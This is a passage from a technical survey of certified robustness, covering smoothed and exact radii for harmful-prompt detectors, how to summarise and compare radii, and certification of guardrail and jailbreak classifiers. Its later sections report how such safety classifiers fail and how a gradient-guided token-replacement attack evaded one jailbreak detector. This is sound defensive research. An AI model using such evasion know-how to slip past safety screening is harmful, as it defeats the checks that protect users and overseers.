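The zero radii follow from the formula for masking. Replacing one token can reduce the detector's share of the votes by 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.1 the original share would have to be exactly 1, which no finite sample can prove. The positive radii are for a detector that flags a prompt on very slight evidence, and they don't apply to one that follows the majority.

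Chen and colleagues prove that if p_A is the only thing known about the detector, no method can guarantee a higher share after the attack, because for some detector with the same p_A the share would fall exactly to the bound. The real detector may be much more robust than this worst case, but showing that would require more information about its behavior.

The guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence for each prompt separately. Because the samples for different prompts are independent, the probability that all 50 bounds hold is guaranteed only to be at least about 60 percent. Reaching 99 percent for the whole list would require about 99.98 percent for each prompt. The certificates cover only replaced tokens, not inserted or deleted ones.

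### Ceilings set by the number of samples

A sample of n copies limits the radius even if every copy receives the same vote. At 99 percent confidence, a unanimous vote proves only that the true share is at least 0.01^(1/n). For the masking detector with β = 0.1 and the threshold of 0.000046, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Copies per prompt | Share proved by a unanimous vote | Largest possible radius |
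|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.955 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99954 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.999954 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999954 | 4 |

Each additional edit requires about ten times as many copies, until the lowest possible share falls below the threshold. Replacing five tokens could reduce the share to 0.00001, which is below the threshold, so no number of copies can certify a radius of 5.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average radius for masking was 1.39 with a sample of 10,000 copies and 1.64 with either 100,000 or a million. Increasing the sample from 100,000 to a million raised the lower bound on the share, but not by enough to bring any prompt's radius to the next whole number. Certifying all their configurations took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs.

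Repeating each harmful request several times in the same prompt makes it easier to recognise under masking, and the ceiling then becomes visible. With three repetitions and β = 0.1, the average radius for one of the smaller models was 3.94. Since no prompt's radius can exceed 4, at least 47 of the 50 prompts must have been at the ceiling. The average then mostly reflects the method's settings and would hide any difference between two models that both reach the ceiling.

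A 2026 study of 5G network control used 100 samples, which limits how large a radius it could certify, and between 75 and 84 percent of its certified decisions reached that maximum. For those decisions, the radius shows that the vote was as strong as 100 samples could register, but not how much further the decision would have held. A report of smoothed radii should therefore state the maximum and how many prompts reached it.

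### How large a radius should be

Enough edits turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a good detector should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the radius. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal eliminates the unsafe meaning. If a request is unsafe only because it combines a harmful action with a target, K is 2. K edits are enough to change the verdict of a judge who always understands the text correctly, so that judge's radius is at most K − 1.

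Hand estimates of K for each of the 50 requests give an average K − 1 of 2.12. GPT-4o's average certified radius of 2.02 is close to this limit, which suggests little room for improvement on such short requests. However, the estimates come from a single group, which did not collect independent annotations to check them.

The limit applies to a detector that judges meaning correctly, so one that makes mistakes can exceed it. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to fill in the masked tokens, the average radius rose to 2.76. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct a harmful request from its context even after the critical words were masked, so the detector kept answering "unsafe".

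In one experiment, the first ten tokens of each prompt stay fixed and only the rest are altered, to model an attacker who adds text at the end. Masking 10 percent of the remaining tokens gives an average radius of 3.87, and masking half gives 12.35. In the extreme case, masking all of them makes the radius infinite, because the detector no longer reads anything the attacker can change. Yet a few words at the end, such as an instruction not to answer the request, can make a harmful prompt harmless, and the detector would miss that change.

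Masking also limits the radius. A copy has all K critical tokens masked with probability β^K, and such a copy should not receive an "unsafe" vote, so p_A can be at most 1 − β^K. For single requests with β = 0.25, this limits the average radius to 2.10, almost the same as the limit from meaning. For requests repeated five times, the limit from meaning rises to 14.60, but the limit from masking rises only to 7.96. The certified average was 6.62. On longer prompts, most of the gap between the certified average and the limit from meaning therefore comes from masking all tokens with the same probability, whether or not they matter to the decision.

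## Summarising a list of exact radii

Certifying a declared domain produces one radius per prompt, but readers usually see only a few statistics of that list. For the quote circuit, Somani gives a minimum of 0.01514986, a median of 0.02260854 and a maximum of 0.03640277. Each supports a different claim, and which of two models looks more robust can depend on the statistic used to compare them.

### The certified-fraction curve

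The certified fraction at size ε is the share of prompts in D whose radius exceeds ε:

F(ε) = (number of prompts x in D with ρ(x) > ε) / (number of prompts in D).

As ε grows, F falls in steps, with a drop at every radius in the list. For five prompts with radii 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, the curve is:

| Perturbation size ε | Prompts with a larger radius | F(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just below 1 | 5 | 1 |
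| from 1 to just below 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| from 2 to just below 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| from 4 to just below 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

The curve first drops below 1 at the smallest radius in the list. No perturbation smaller than this radius changes the decision on any prompt in D.

At least half of the prompts keep their decisions under any perturbation smaller than the median radius. The median does not show which prompts these are, and they could all belong to one class.

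The curve reaches 0 at the largest radius in the list, beyond which no prompt is certified. If the radii are exact, then at any larger radius every prompt has some perturbation that changes the decision, but the prompts may be safe much further out if the radii are only lower bounds.

The mean radius is the area under the curve. A prompt with radius ρ(x) raises the curve by 1/|D| at every size from 0 to ρ(x), where |D| is the number of prompts, so it adds ρ(x)/|D| to the area. Summing over all prompts gives the mean radius. In the example, the area is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 3, and the mean is 15/5 = 3. Zhai and colleagues note the same identity for image classifiers.

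The mean radius does not guarantee that any particular share of the prompts is safe. Nine radii of 0.001 and one of 10 have a mean of about 1, although nine of the ten prompts fail at a perturbation size of 0.001.

### Reading the 1,280-prompt summary

The smallest radius is 1.51 times the tested size of 0.01, so the weakest prompt's margin would have to shrink by about a third before the claim at 0.01 failed.

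The median is only 1.49 times the minimum, so the weakest prompt is not an outlier. Deleting the 639 prompts with the smallest radii would raise the minimum by at most 49 percent. The maximum is 2.40 times the minimum, so the curve falls from 1 to 0 between about 0.015 and 0.036.

The minimum, median and maximum radii don't determine how the certified fraction falls as the perturbation size grows. At a size of 0.02, the fraction could be anywhere from 50 to 99.9 percent. The mean radius must lie between 0.0188 and 0.0296, because half of the radii lie between the minimum and the median and the other half between the median and the maximum. The per-prompt records in Somani's release are enough to compute both the fraction and the mean exactly.

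The paper's abstract gives the minimum radius as 0.01515, slightly more than the 0.01514986 in its results. The difference is about one part in 100,000 and has no practical importance, but the rounded claim is false because some perturbation of size 0.0151499, which is below 0.01515, changes the decision on the weakest prompt.

Authors should therefore round certified radii down, in this case to 0.0151 or 0.01514. They should also avoid rounding certified fractions up. For example, 1,279 out of 1,280 is 99.92 percent, and rounding it to 100 percent would make a refuted claim about every prompt look proved. The maximum radius should be rounded up, to 0.0365, when it is used as the size beyond which no prompt is safe.

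### The case against the average

Researchers who work on randomised smoothing often rank models by average certified radius, the mean radius with wrong answers counted as 0. Zhai and colleagues adopted it because two models are hard to compare unless one has higher certified accuracy at every radius. For example, at one noise level on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their model was correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 59 percent of test images, against 57 percent for an earlier model. At radius 0.75, their model managed 43 percent and the earlier model 47 percent. Their model had the higher average, 0.556 against 0.538, but the averages don't show that the earlier model did better at the larger radius.

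*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should stop using the average radius. Seven of the 13 papers it reviews from leading conferences claimed a new best result based solely on this number.

They prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough noisy copies of each input. In their example, two classes are equally common. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. Another is right on 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote is always right. Their average radii depend on the number of copies:

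| Copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier that is always right by majority |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead.

Sun and colleagues also showed that neglecting difficult inputs can raise the average radius. During training, they discarded hard images, gave easy ones more weight, and searched for noise that still made the model misclassify the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 at a medium noise level, the average radius rose from 0.562 with ordinary training on noisy images to 0.760 with their training, slightly above the best earlier method. The share of images that the model classified correctly fell from 68.7 to 59.3 percent.

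Some of these problems are specific to smoothing. An exact last-layer radius does not depend on how many copies are sampled. It is also proportional to the margin, whereas a smoothed radius rises steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising the winner's share of the votes from 99 to 99.9 percent adds as much to a smoothed radius as raising it from 0 to 76 percent.

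The constant classifier can make the average arbitrarily large for exact radii too. If we add a large constant c to the single quote's logit in a two-token classifier, the model answers "single quote" on every prompt, and every radius grows without limit as c grows. Setting the radius to 0 on the half of the prompts that the model gets wrong does not bound the average, because the radii on the other half still grow with c.

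Sun and colleagues recommend instead reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii or, if the number of copies varies, the whole distribution of vote shares. The counterpart for exact radii is the certified-fraction curve. One model is more robust than another on D if its curve is at least as high at every perturbation size and higher at some, provided the radii are in comparable units. If the curves cross, which model is more robust depends on the perturbation size that matters to the user.

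### Frequency and severity

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) defines two statistics for a chosen size ε. Adversarial frequency is the probability that an input fails at that size, meaning that its radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average radius among the inputs that fail. Over a declared domain, the frequency is 1 − F(ε). In the five-prompt example with ε = 2, the frequency is 3/5 and the severity is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or about 1.67.

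The name "severity" is confusing because a smaller severity means a less robust model. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats both definitions. Like Bastani and colleagues, it treats frequency as the more important measure and severity as useful for separating models with similar frequencies.

Severity, the average radius of the failures, can get worse even when a model fails less often. Bastani and colleagues tested a digit classifier with ε set to 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Training it on adversarial examples lowered the frequency of failures from 7.15 to 5.03 percent, but their average radius also fell, from 12.4 to 11.7, and a smaller radius is worse. This happens if training mostly repairs failures close to the threshold, because the failures that remain have smaller radii on average.

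Multiplying the frequency by (ε − severity) avoids the problem. The product is the average amount by which radii fall short of ε, with prompts whose radii are above ε counted as 0. It is also the area between the certified-fraction curve and a horizontal line at height 1, from 0 to ε. For the digit classifier, the product fell from 0.54 to 0.42, which is an improvement.

These figures are based on estimated radii. Bastani and colleagues searched only the region around each image where the network is linear, which can overestimate a radius and so underestimate the frequency. With an earlier attack, the estimated frequency for the same network before the extra training was only 1.32 percent. Exact radii remove this error. For the quote circuit at ε = 0.01, the frequency is exactly 0 and the severity is undefined because there are no failures to average.

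### What distorts the statistics

Duplicate prompts do not affect the minimum or the maximum. If every prompt appears equally often, as in Somani's discarded pilot, they do not affect the curve either, and only the number of prompts is misleading. Uneven duplication changes the curve. Suppose one of ten prompts fails, so the certified fraction is 90 percent. If the list contains each of the other nine prompts ten times, the fraction becomes 90/91, or 98.9 percent. Prompts that differ only in a variable name can have much the same effect. A check for uniqueness will not catch them, but separate figures for each template would.

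When classes are imbalanced, the mean radius can hide a loss of robustness in the rarer class. For example, suppose a two-token classifier answers every prompt correctly on a domain where 90 percent of the prompts need a single quote and the rest need a double quote. If K is the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two unembedding vectors, adding a small constant c to the single quote's logit raises the radius of every single-quote prompt by c/K and lowers the radius of every double-quote prompt by the same amount. The mean rises by 0.8c/K, even though the double-quote prompts are now easier to disrupt. On a balanced domain such as Somani's, the mean would not change.

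Reporting the minimum radius for each class shows the shift. If the two minima differ, the model's developer can change the constant to raise the smaller one by half the difference.

Wrong answers should be counted separately, because a single one with a radius of 0 makes the minimum 0. A second curve can show the share of prompts whose answers are both correct and stable. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports this share as certified accuracy and counts abstentions as failures, so that a classifier cannot score well by predicting the majority class under noise. This safeguard works only if the classes are reasonably balanced. If 90 percent of inputs belong to one class, always predicting that class gives 90 percent certified accuracy at every perturbation size.

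A single infinite radius makes the mean infinite. Infinite radii are rare at the last layer but common when the radius counts prompt edits. Averaging only the finite values can lower the mean when robustness improves. For example, flip distances of 1, 1 and 10 have a mean of 4, but if the third prompt becomes impossible to flip, the mean of the finite values drops to 1. The minimum and the curve avoid this problem, although the curve then levels off at the share of prompts with infinite radii instead of falling to 0.

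If the verifier returned "unknown" for some prompts, it is safest to draw two curves, one that counts those prompts as failing and one that counts them as surviving. The true curve lies between them. In Somani's retrained small model with BandNorm, the verifier could not settle 64 of the 128 prompts in each task. If it proved the other 64 safe, the certified fraction was between 50 and 100 percent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report inconclusive verdicts separately in *ProCerDCL*, with 817 acceptances, 19 inconclusive verdicts and 4 rejections when checking whether compiled models make the same decisions as the originals.

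Some methods stop searching at a fixed size and leave larger radii unmeasured. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares certified radii with radii found by an attack that searched up to 5 pixels. The attack reached this limit on 18 of 100 images, and the average ratio of 3.41 between the two radii covers only the other 82. Such gaps can affect a median less than a mean. The 18 unmeasured attack radii are all in the upper half of the list, so the median attack radius of the 100 images does not depend on their exact values.

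Ties matter most when radii are whole numbers. In the four-slot template from the previous section, 10 of the 16 prompts have a flip distance of 1. The share with a flip distance greater than 1 is 6/16, but the share with a flip distance of at least 1 is 16/16. "Greater than" is correct for exact radii, because a change equal to the radius can alter the decision. Smoothing certificates usually cover perturbations equal to the certified radius, so "at least" is correct for them.

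### Radii from different models

Suppose we multiply a model's final residual by 10 and divide every unembedding vector by 10. The logits do not change, because

(u_t / 10) · (10 r) = u_t · r,

and any constants stay as they were. The model therefore makes the same decision on every prompt, with the same margins. But the divisor in the radius formula is now a tenth of what it was, so every radius is ten times as large.

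Multiplying the program head's output weights by 10 and dividing the unembedding vectors by 10 would raise the smallest radius in Somani's circuit to about 0.151. Scaling in the opposite direction would reduce the largest radius to about 0.0036, so all 1,280 prompts would fail at ε = 0.01. The original circuit and both rescaled versions respond to prompts identically. A last-layer radius is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the model's residual, and a larger raw radius is not evidence of a more robust model.

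Dividing each radius by the largest absolute coordinate of that prompt's residual removes the overall scale. In a model without constants in its logits, the result lies between 0 and 1. It still depends on the choice of coordinates, since multiplying each coordinate by a different factor and dividing the matching unembedding weights by that factor can change it. Within one two-token classifier, the formula for the radius has the same divisor for every prompt, so ratios between radii, such as Somani's 1.49 and 2.40, do not change under any such rescaling.

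Units also differ between methods that perturb the input. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, compare two defences for text classifiers, one certified against any insertion, deletion or substitution of words and the other against substitutions only. Both have a median radius of 2 on film reviews. Because the first certificate covers more kinds of edit, Huang and colleagues also count the texts within each certified radius. The median count is at least 10^14.49 for the first defence and 10^14.02 for the second, a ratio of about three.

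Mahler (2026), in *Kernel of Partition Paths*, uses a distance defined by a random forest's trees to certify models built from that forest. Retraining the forest can change the distance, so radii computed before and after retraining may have different units.

Radii in different norms can sometimes be compared using a worst-case conversion. The intrusion-detection study calculates that changing every feature by up to 0.05 can produce an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the dataset. An ℓ2 radius of 0.15 therefore does not guarantee safety against all such changes, even though 0.15 is larger than 0.05.

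### A census or a sample

Somani's summary is a census of D, so neither the minimum nor the certified fraction of 100 percent at 0.01 needs a confidence interval. An interval would wrongly suggest that the 1,280 prompts are a random sample from a larger population. (Smoothed radii remain uncertain even in a census.)

Some finite domains are too large to certify in full. A template with 30 on/off slots, for example, has more than a billion prompts. One can instead draw n of the N prompts at random without replacement and count the number k whose radius exceeds a size ε chosen beforehand. The ratio k/n estimates the certified fraction.

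If M prompts in the whole domain have a radius above ε, the probability that exactly k of them appear in the sample is

C(M, k) × C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

The number of certified prompts in a random sample drawn without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution. Suppose the sample contains k certified prompts, and let M be the number certified among all N prompts. The lower limit for M with 95 percent confidence is the smallest M for which a count of k or more has a probability above 5 percent. Dividing this limit by N gives a lower limit for the certified fraction.

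*Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives an exact method for computing two-sided intervals with the smallest possible average size. *Shortest fixed-width confidence intervals for a bounded parameter* (2025) covers the case where the user fixes the interval's width in advance.

Suppose someone had certified only 100 of the 1,280 prompts, chosen at random, and all 100 had a radius above 0.01. If 36 of the 1,280 had a radius of 0.01 or less, the sample would miss all of them with a probability of 5.1 percent; if 37 did, the probability would be 4.7 percent. One could therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 1,244 prompts, or 97.1 percent, had a radius above 0.01. For a domain of a billion prompts, the same result would give a lower limit of 97.0 percent, so the precision depends almost entirely on the size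 of the sample.

The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it shrinks to a single point when every item passes. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals with a nominal confidence of 95 percent contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. If 97 prompts out of 100 survive, the three common intervals for a large domain are:

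| Method | 95 percent interval for the certified fraction |
|---|---|
| Textbook (normal approximation) | 93.6 to 100.4 percent |
| Wilson | 91.5 to 99.0 percent |
| Clopper-Pearson | 91.4 to 99.4 percent |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval to Clopper-Pearson's, which tends to be wider than necessary. Clopper-Pearson seems better for a certificate because its coverage never falls below the stated level, while Wilson's coverage is approximate.

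These intervals assume that the sample size was fixed in advance. Checking the interval repeatedly and stopping when it looks good enough raises the risk of error above the stated 5 percent. Li and colleagues describe corrections for repeated checks. They also warn that if 1 percent of cases are violations, 100 independent draws will still contain none 37 percent of the time.

The hypergeometric interval remains valid when prompts are similar, provided each prompt is drawn individually. Drawing a few templates and certifying all of their prompts does not meet this condition, and the number of templates then matters more than the number of prompts. For such clustered data, Bowyer and colleagues found that textbook intervals were unreliable in small samples, even after the standard correction for clustering.

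The minimum radius over a sample is only an upper bound on the minimum over the domain, because the domain contains the sampled prompts and others. If one of the 1,280 prompts had a radius close to 0, a random sample of 100 would miss it 92 percent of the time. Finding it with 95 percent probability would require certifying 1,216 prompts.

The smallest radius in a random sample can be used to bound the fraction of prompts in the domain that have a smaller radius. For a random sample of 100 from the 1,280 prompts, the same calculation as before gives 95 percent confidence that at most 36 prompts have a radius below the sample minimum.

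### What a complete report states

A reader needs the following information to interpret a list of radii:

1. The model, the candidate tokens, the perturbation interface and the norm, with the typical size of the residual if the perturbation enters there.
2. The number of distinct prompts, with a breakdown by class and by template.
3. Whether the radii are exact, certified lower bounds or estimates, and the largest value the method could have returned.
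4. The number of wrong answers, unknown outcomes, infinite radii and exact ties between candidates.
5. The minimum, rounded down, for the whole domain and for each class, and the prompt that attains it.
6. The certified-fraction curve or, better, the full list of radii, which for 1,280 prompts is a very small file.
7. Whether the list covers the whole domain. If it is a sample, the report should explain how the prompts were chosen and give an interval for each certified fraction.

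## What the certificate guarantees and what it leaves open

Somani's results give two guarantees for the quote circuit: a correct decision on each of the 1,280 prompts in D, and a safe distance around each prompt's final residual. Whether either of them survives a change depends on what changes:

| Change | Last-layer radius | Check over D |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of the final residual of a prompt in D | Covers it if it is smaller than the radius | Does not cover it |
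| Edit that leads to another prompt in D | Not needed | Covers it |
| Edit that leads to a prompt outside D | Does not cover it | Does not cover it |
| Change to the model | Covers it only with a proved bound on how far the residual moves | Does not cover it until someone repeats the check |

### Four kinds of change

The certificate covers any disturbance, whatever its cause, that moves each coordinate of the final residual by less than the radius. For the weakest prompt in D, this includes a shift of 0.005 in all 768 coordinates at once, but not a shift of 0.05 in a single coordinate.

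Checking an edit that turns one prompt in D into another doesn't require a radius, because the verifier has evaluated both prompts. The 1,280 evaluations cover all 1,637,120 ways of replacing one prompt in D with another, however many tokens differ. In 819,200 of these cases, the two prompts need different closing quotes, and the decision changes as it should.

If an edit produces a prompt outside D, the list has no entry for the new prompt, and the radius applies only to the old prompt's residual. The circuit may still be right, but Somani's counterexample shows it can be wrong.

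A change to the model generally invalidates both guarantees. If only the earlier layers change, and each residual in D provably moves by less than its radius, the decisions do not change. Changes to the unembedding vectors move the decision boundary, so they need a different calculation. If no entry of these vectors changes by more than κ, each logit changes by at most κ‖r(x)‖₁, and the margin falls by at most 2κ‖r(x)‖₁. In the toy example with residual (3, 1) and margin 2, the decision stays the same for any κ below 0.25. Repeating the whole verification is simpler for a circuit as small as Somani's, and takes about a minute.

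The guarantees also do not extend to the full model around the circuit. Somani found that the full model chose the correct quote on all 1,280 prompts, but this was measured, not proved. Removing the program head from the circuit leaves 640 correct decisions. Switching it off in the full model, together with a second program head that the final circuit does not use, leaves 1,256, because the model has a backup route that existed before Somani installed the programs. An edge can therefore be necessary in the circuit but have little effect in the full model.

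### Why the radius does not cover a rewritten prompt

Rewriting a prompt x as x′ moves the final residual by r(x′) − r(x). If this movement is smaller than ρ(x), the decision stays the same. But measuring the movement requires running the model on x′ as far as the final residual. Only the unembedding then remains, and for two candidate tokens, two dot products give the decision directly, so the radius isn't needed to check whether the decision changed.

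For movements larger than the radius, distance alone does not determine the classifier's decision. If a rewrite moves the toy residual from (3, 1) to (5, 2), the movement is 2, twice the radius, but the classifier still chooses the single quote. A rewrite that moves it from (3, 1) to (1.8, 2.1) changes the decision, although the movement is only 1.2.

The radius is useful when someone can bound the movement without running the model on each new input. This is possible for rounding error, as in the transfer condition for running models, and for an edit when there is a proved bound on how strongly the earlier layers react to it.

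### Bounds proved in advance

Suppose a proof shows that one edit moves the final residual by at most L, whatever the text. Then k edits move it by at most kL, and the decision cannot change as long as kL is less than ρ(x). If L were 0.004, a value invented for illustration, the smallest radius in Somani's list would allow three edits and the largest nine. This guarantee would also cover prompts outside D.

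L cannot cover every edit. Replacing the opening quote should change the decision, and any edit that changes it moves the residual by at least ρ(x). If L covers this edit, then L is at least ρ(x) and cannot certify even one edit. The proof must therefore cover only edits that should not change the decision, such as those inside the string.

For the quote circuit, such a proof might be easy. The final residual depends only on what the program head reads. If the head's rule always selects only the opening quote, as in the toy version used to explain folding, changing any other token leaves the residual unchanged. L would be zero for these edits, and no radius would be necessary. The hard part is proving that the rule still selects the right position in unfamiliar text, for example when the string contains an apostrophe. Somani makes no such claim, but anyone can examine the program in the public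 release.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, build convolutional text classifiers that limit the effect of text edits. They measure edits by the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and calculate how much each layer can magnify them. During training, they divide each layer's output by this factor so that the whole network magnifies edits by a factor of at most 1 (*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, 2026). One run of the classifier then gives a safe number of edits for any text, including texts outside the finite set of prompts.

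The certified radii are small. On news articles, the classifier was correct and certified against one character edit for 38.80 percent of texts, and against two edits for 13.93 percent. The method also depends on the convolutional design, so it does not directly provide a bound for a transformer.

The voting classifier of Huang and colleagues also covers every text within a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. They prove that, for a fixed number of edits, their bound is weakest when all the edits are substitutions, so checking that case is enough.

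### How many sentences a vector region contains

A certified region around a prompt contains infinitely many vectors but may contain no other prompt. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between regions of vectors and sets of sentences, which they call the embedding gap.

Casadio and colleagues used two collections of sentences, one containing questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot and the other containing medical queries. Each also includes unrelated sentences for contrast. A language model turns every sentence into a vector, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies it. They drew a cube around each of the 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical queries in their training data, allowing every coordinate to move by 0.005. A verifier then tried to prove that the network gives the same answer throughout each cube.

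Verification succeeded for 88.67 percent of the cubes around robot questions and 97.86 percent of those around medical queries. Casadio and colleagues also tested whether reworded versions of the original sentences fell inside the cubes. They reworded the sentences by rule, for example by deleting a letter or changing a verb's tense, and also used a language model for the medical queries. Of 144,500 reworded robot questions, 1.95 percent fell inside any cube. Of 11,209 reworded medical queries, ten did (0.09 percent).

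Larger cubes captured more sentences but were much harder to verify. When every coordinate could move by 0.05, the cubes contained 38.47 percent of the reworded robot questions and 28.49 percent of the medical queries. The same verifier proved none of the robot cubes and 5 percent of the medical cubes.

A cube allows the same movement in every direction, but rewording a sentence moves its vector much further in some directions than in others. Casadio and colleagues therefore generated several rewordings of each sentence, rotated the axes to fit the data, and drew the smallest box around the rewordings' vectors. The best boxes contained 47.67 percent of the reworded robot questions and 28.74 percent of the reworded medical queries. A more precise verifier verified 11.69 percent of the robot boxes and 61.57 percent of the medical boxes. Training the network on difficult points inside boxes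 of the same kind raised these shares to 45.12 and 82.24 percent, respectively.

The percentages of sentences include those in boxes that the verifier could not prove. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only sentences in proved boxes. These boxes contained 21.65 percent of the robot questions and 70.6 percent of the medical queries. But they tested 44,013 and 15,530 sentences, exactly the numbers of rewordings from which they had built the boxes, before they filtered out poor ones. If these are the same sentences, the result mostly reflects how many boxes the verifier proved and gives little evidence about new wordings.

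A proved box can also contain sentences that belong in the other class. For example, one rewording changed a question about whether the user was talking to a human into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If a proved box contains this sentence, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it. At most 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a sentence from the other class, and none of the medical boxes did.

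That count assumes that the rewordings kept their original labels. Two people checked a sample of robot questions reworded by a language model. One judged that only 78 percent had clearly kept the right label, the other only 70 percent, and they often disagreed about which ones.

Somani's radii at the final residual also leave open which other prompts each ball contains. For prompts in D, one could find out by comparing the 1,280 residuals with one another. Checking whether a prompt outside D lies in a ball again requires running the model.

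### Two certified safety classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied similar boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content before a chatbot answers. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a prompt into a final vector h and computes a score from w · h + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant. It flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

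Researchers drew a box around the final vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts, then smaller boxes around clusters of them. The lowest value of w · h + b in a box has a closed formula, because each coordinate can take its worst value independently. For a cube of half-width ε around a vector r, this minimum is w · r + b − ε‖w‖₁, the worst-case margin from the last-layer formula.

No classifier passed for any set of boxes. A box can fail because of a point in an empty corner, far from any real prompt, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn such a point back into text. But they also ran the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts, and some prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold they used. A box that contains a misclassified prompt has to fail, so running the prompts was enough to reveal the problem here. The Llama classifier had flagged all 100 toxic prompts in a smaller test, which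 shows that a longer list can reveal errors a shorter one misses.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and calculated how much of the fitted probability lay above each classifier's usual threshold. It was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions, which can differ considerably from real prompts. By comparison, in the smaller test BERT flagged 86 of the 100 toxic prompts and Llama flagged all 100. Neither the boxes nor the distributions cover the step from text to final vector.

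The region can instead be placed at the other end of the model, around the token embeddings. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studied a small linear classifier for toxic comments. It reads one token at a time and updates a running state:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t,

where u_t is the embedding of token t, x_t the state after it, and A and B are matrices of learned weights. The region allows every coordinate of every embedding to move by up to δ. A disturbance early in the text passes through A again at each later token. If the absolute values in every row of A add up to less than 1, the disturbance shrinks at each step, and the total effect stays bounded however long the text is.

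Thapliyal trained one model with a penalty that kept the largest row sum just below 1 and another without the penalty, whose largest row sum was 1.091. For δ = 0.0001, the first model's decision was provably stable on 59 percent of the comments it classified correctly, compared with 41 percent for the second. For δ = 0.001, the figures were 25.7 and 0.3 percent.

Thapliyal describes the calculation as exact, but it tracks a separate range for each coordinate of the state and so can exaggerate the effect of a disturbance. For example, if two coordinates always have the same value and the score is their difference, the score never changes, but the calculation allows for a change because it treats the two ranges separately. The percentages are therefore lower bounds. Since this classifier's score is a weighted sum of all the embedding coordinates, a closed formula gives the exact radius as the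 absolute score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

Even an exact radius at this scale would give little information about edits to text. A δ of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing. A δ of 0.001 reaches only the closest pairs of synonyms. Thapliyal presents these comparisons as a rough guide, not a guarantee about edits.

In the same study, a larger, nonlinear classifier withstood small shifts of the embeddings in one test but was easily evaded by changes of wording. Thapliyal trained it to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content. The proof for the small classifier does not apply to it. An attack that shifted the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5 reduced the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the classifier still flagged them all. Another attack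 replaced tokens, using the model's gradients to help choose the replacements. Within ten steps, it evaded the classifier on all 30 harmful prompts tested, although prompts wrapped in role-play instructions resisted it.

### Paraphrases listed in advance

Another approach is to list the rewordings. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested this on embeddings used for document search. For each text, a language model wrote 25 paraphrases that should keep the meaning and 15 edits that should change it, such as a negation or a different name. Three other models checked the results. Koomullil then tested whether every edit that changes the meaning moves the embedding further than every paraphrase, in which case some distance separates the two groups.

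For 209 short questions, this separation condition held in 29.7 percent of cases with one embedding model and 19.6 percent with another. The embeddings of short texts appear to follow wording more than meaning, and a negation may change only one or two words while a good paraphrase can replace most of them. The condition held for 96.7 percent of the questions with the first model when the paraphrases differed only in spacing, capitals or punctuation and the other edits replaced a name. It held for 45 percent when the paraphrases were heavily reworded and the other edits changed a single detail.

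In a second pilot, with 64 passages of about 110 tokens, the condition held for all 64 with the first model and for 63 with the second. This is surprising, because replacing one name changes a smaller share of a long passage than of a short question. In at least half of the passages, the closest edit that changed the meaning had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less to the original. The edited passages may have differed from the originals in other ways, such as length. Koomullil recommends repeating the test on other kinds of text before relying on it.

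The largest movement among the listed paraphrases gives a sound bound on how much any document's similarity score can change, but it was a poor predictor of whether a paraphrase would change the ten highest-ranked documents. With short questions, 81 to 85 percent of paraphrases changed the top ten, and the bound could not be used to separate those paraphrases from the rest.

Koomullil had to embed every paraphrase to find the largest movement. With those embeddings, a user can compute the search results for each paraphrase directly, so the bound adds little information about the listed paraphrases, just as a radius adds nothing once the model has run on a new prompt. The bound is more useful for documents added later, because the user can limit the change in their scores without comparing each paraphrase with them.

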